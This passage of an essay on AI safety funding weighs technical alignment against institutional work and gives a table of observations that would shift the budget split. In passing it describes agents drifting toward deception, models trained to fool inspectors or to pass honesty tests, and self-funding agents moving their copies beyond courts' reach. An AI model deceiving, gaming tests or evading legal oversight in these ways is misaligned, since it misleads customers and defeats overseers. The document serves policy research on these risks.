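### Mistakes and their signs

A funder who mistakenly counts all governance work as work on selection will see a well-funded field and conclude that the next dollar should go to technical work. A funder can check a grant by asking which AI systems would have more or fewer copies if it succeeded. A liability rule that makes dishonest agents unprofitable would clearly lead to fewer copies of them. A report on how a ministry should buy software may have no such effect on any system, in which case the grant belongs under general governance.

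*Treating the long run as imminent.* Assadi thinks an evolutionary future is reasonably likely, but says this is very different from expecting a sudden catastrophe. He mentions the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose predictions of imminent disaster from population growth were badly wrong. A proposal probably makes this mistake if it has a deadline but no estimate of how fast systems copy themselves or how much alignment slows them. Hanson warned AI Impacts that premature urgency can damage credibility. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that it is time for space colonies, so people may not listen when it finally is.

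Funding models with no measurable variable is a mistake, because a model can't guide a budget until somebody measures what goes into it. The numbers in Lo and Zhao's model that nobody can yet estimate well are therefore good subjects for the next grant. El and Zou measured one such variable, deception, and released their simulations so that others could repeat the test. An applicant who can't name a result that would change their mind is a sign of trouble. Pure theory can still pass this check. Ely and Szentes had no data, but their theorem identifies something to measure, the share of a system's output that goes into making more of itself.

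One mistake is to assume that one research programme can wait for the other, which leaves the later one with no staff, budget or starting date. Some technical researchers expect aligned AI to design the institutions later. That works only if enough time remains and the developers who own the AI want those institutions. Some economists assume the opposite, that engineers will supply whatever tests a rule requires. But a tax rebate for honest agents, for example, is useless until somebody can measure honesty in a model that has learned to pass tests.

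### When to move money

A funder should decide which observations would change the budget before making them, as Hall did with unemployment, because it is too easy to explain surprises away afterward. Benchmark scores are a poor basis for such changes. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even OpenAI's GDPval, an expensive test built from realistic work tasks, is a flawed way to predict when AI can do people's jobs. Data on what customers buy and which agents they keep running is more informative about selection.

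The table starts from the illustrative split of 58 to 42 and changes one judgement at a time.

| Observation | Change to the model | New split, technical to institutional |
|---|---|---|
| In several independent studies, agents still drift toward deception after many dealings with customers who can leave reviews | Chance of continued selection rises to 75% | 48 to 52 |
| One developer pulls steadily further ahead for two years | Chance falls to 40% | 68 to 32 |
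| Rival developers adopt cheap alignment methods without any rule requiring it | Technical payoff under selection rises from 2 to 5 | 65 to 35 |
| Outside inspectors reliably judge closed models trained to fool them | Payoffs under selection rise from 2 to 4 for technical work and from 5 to 8 for institutional work | 53 to 47 |
| A trial tax on copies drives most of them abroad within a year | Institutional payoffs halve | 73 to 27 |

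If the field were already split 58 to 42, ignoring any one of these observations would cost it no more than about 5% of its budget. That is too little to justify closing a good research group, so a funder should respond through new grants. But a field split 97 to 3 would be far out of balance in every row.

Hanson said he would start to worry about AI displacing people once AI earned a large share of world income. AI revenue has since grown very quickly, though people still earn far more. For copy-selection, a narrower and more useful measure would be the share of AI agents that earn enough to cover their own computing costs. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* notes that AI still struggles to run a business, so that share is probably still small.

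If it rises quickly, the kind of institutional work should change as well as the amount. Liability and insurance depend on an owner who can lose money. An agent that pays for its own copies and can move them before a court acts may have no such owner. Funders should then shift money from research on liability toward controls on chips, electricity and data centres, which an agent can't do without.
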